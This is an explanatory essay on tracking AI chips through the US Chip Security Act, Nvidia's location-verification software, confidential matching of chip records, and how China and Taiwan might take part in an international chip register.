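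The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would extend record-keeping to chips that have already left the factory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, its sponsor Huizenga announced in *UNANIMOUS*. Political Wire reported on 3 December, in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding the chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his backing was the last approval the chip bills needed before being added. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, so the act will probably become law, but it had not as of 4 December.

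The Chip Security Act leaves much of the detail to the Commerce Department. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be software that reports a chip's location or "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners can prepare for periodic audits, and says inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice. The objection is sound, given that prosecutors say one smuggling group fooled two inspections with replicas. Location data from software would be much harder to fake.

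The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the act's location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't comment on Foster's account.

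Two weeks later, Nvidia took a step in that direction. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date and that the tool covers 100,000 GPUs. That is fewer than the 136,000 in Megaspeed's customs records, and about 1.4% of the 7 million H100s, H200s and Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025.

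The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Johor from Shanghai but may not be enough to tell Johor from Singapore, or Hong Kong from Shenzhen, so a body that wanted separate accounts for neighbouring places would still need customs records. The software produces data for Nvidia and, according to Faisal, for American government audits, so other countries would have to trust the results.

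### Secrecy and the lopsided supply of data

Nvidia has good commercial reasons to keep its customer list confidential, and many countries' laws stop customs officers from sharing individual companies' declarations. Older international bodies manage similar confidentiality problems. One of the eight countries that have declared chemical weapons asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) not to publish its name, and the OPCW still verified the destruction of that country's stockpile.

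An international body running a chip register could also match reports without seeing most of the details. The seller and buyer could each turn a chip's identification number into a coded fingerprint and send only that to the body. Matching fingerprints would confirm the transfer. Identification numbers are fairly predictable, so the two companies would have to add a secret password to stop outsiders from guessing numbers until they found a match. This would protect trade secrets, but two dishonest companies could still confirm a delivery that never happened.

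Most of the data would come from Nvidia and TSMC, which hold the main records and which the US government can require to hand them over. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust a list of chips from Nvidia, and American officials would have little reason to trust one from Huawei. So the international body's inspectors would need access to factories in both countries, including those of the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

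China also has a lot to lose from an honest opening declaration. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smugglers brought in about a third of the computing power in the country. Identification numbers for those chips would help American investigators find the first buyers and trace the smugglers from there. Declaring Huawei's output would show Washington how well its controls on chip manufacturing are working.

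A deal could reduce the first of these drawbacks by having inspectors put their own tags on every chip they found at the start, without asking where it came from. Inspectors would then be unable to match those chips to factory records, so any chips China hid at that stage would be hard to find. Many American politicians would also see the deal as an amnesty for smuggling.

China might not refuse, because it has accepted reporting duties when other powers had them too. It told the IAEA in 1991 that it would report its nuclear trade with countries that lack nuclear weapons, and it belongs to the OPCW. The OPCW carried out 13 inspections in China in 2024 of chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned there, though China benefits from having those destroyed. For chips, the United States would have to declare far more than China, including computing power that its leading AI companies regard as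 a trade secret. That might make China more willing to sign an agreement, but it would also make US approval harder to get.

### Taiwan

A register that starts at the factory has to include Taiwan, which isn't a member of the United Nations or the IAEA, but nuclear inspectors have worked there for more than 50 years. The IAEA, the United States and the government in Taipei signed an agreement on inspections in December 1971, days before the IAEA's board recognised Beijing as the only representative of China. The IAEA still applies the agreement. It treats its dealings with Taipei as non-governmental and refers to the island as "Taiwan, China". Taiwan has also accepted the stronger checks in the Additional Protocol.

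The arrangement has lasted largely because of American leverage, since the United States supplied Taiwan's reactors and fuel and could stop. When a Taiwanese scientist revealed secret work on nuclear weapons in 1988, the United States pressured Taiwan into closing the research reactor involved. Beijing had no reason to object to inspections that helped keep Taiwan from getting the bomb.

Some of this also applies to chips. TSMC relies on American equipment and customers, so Washington could press Taiwan to take part. Beijing would benefit from seeing how many chips TSMC makes for American companies. But Taiwan regards TSMC as central to its security, and would worry far more about admitting inspectors from a body in which China had influence than it did about letting inspectors count fuel rods. It would probably want the right to reject individual inspectors, which countries already have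 under IAEA agreements.

The World Trade Organization offers a different precedent, having admitted Taiwan in January 2002, weeks after China, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". The name avoids the question of statehood, and both governments accept it in an organisation that deals with trade. Joining the international body on the same terms would let Taiwan report its own exports of AI servers, so the body wouldn't have to work them out from the figures of Taiwan's trading partners.

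If Beijing blocked that too, the body could ask Nvidia and other designers how many chips they received from TSMC. Their reports would cover nearly all of TSMC's AI chips, and inspectors could check the reports against the designers' audited revenue. But the body would depend even more on American companies, and a designer that lied about its identity, as Huawei's supplier Sophgo allegedly did, could still leave chips out of its report.
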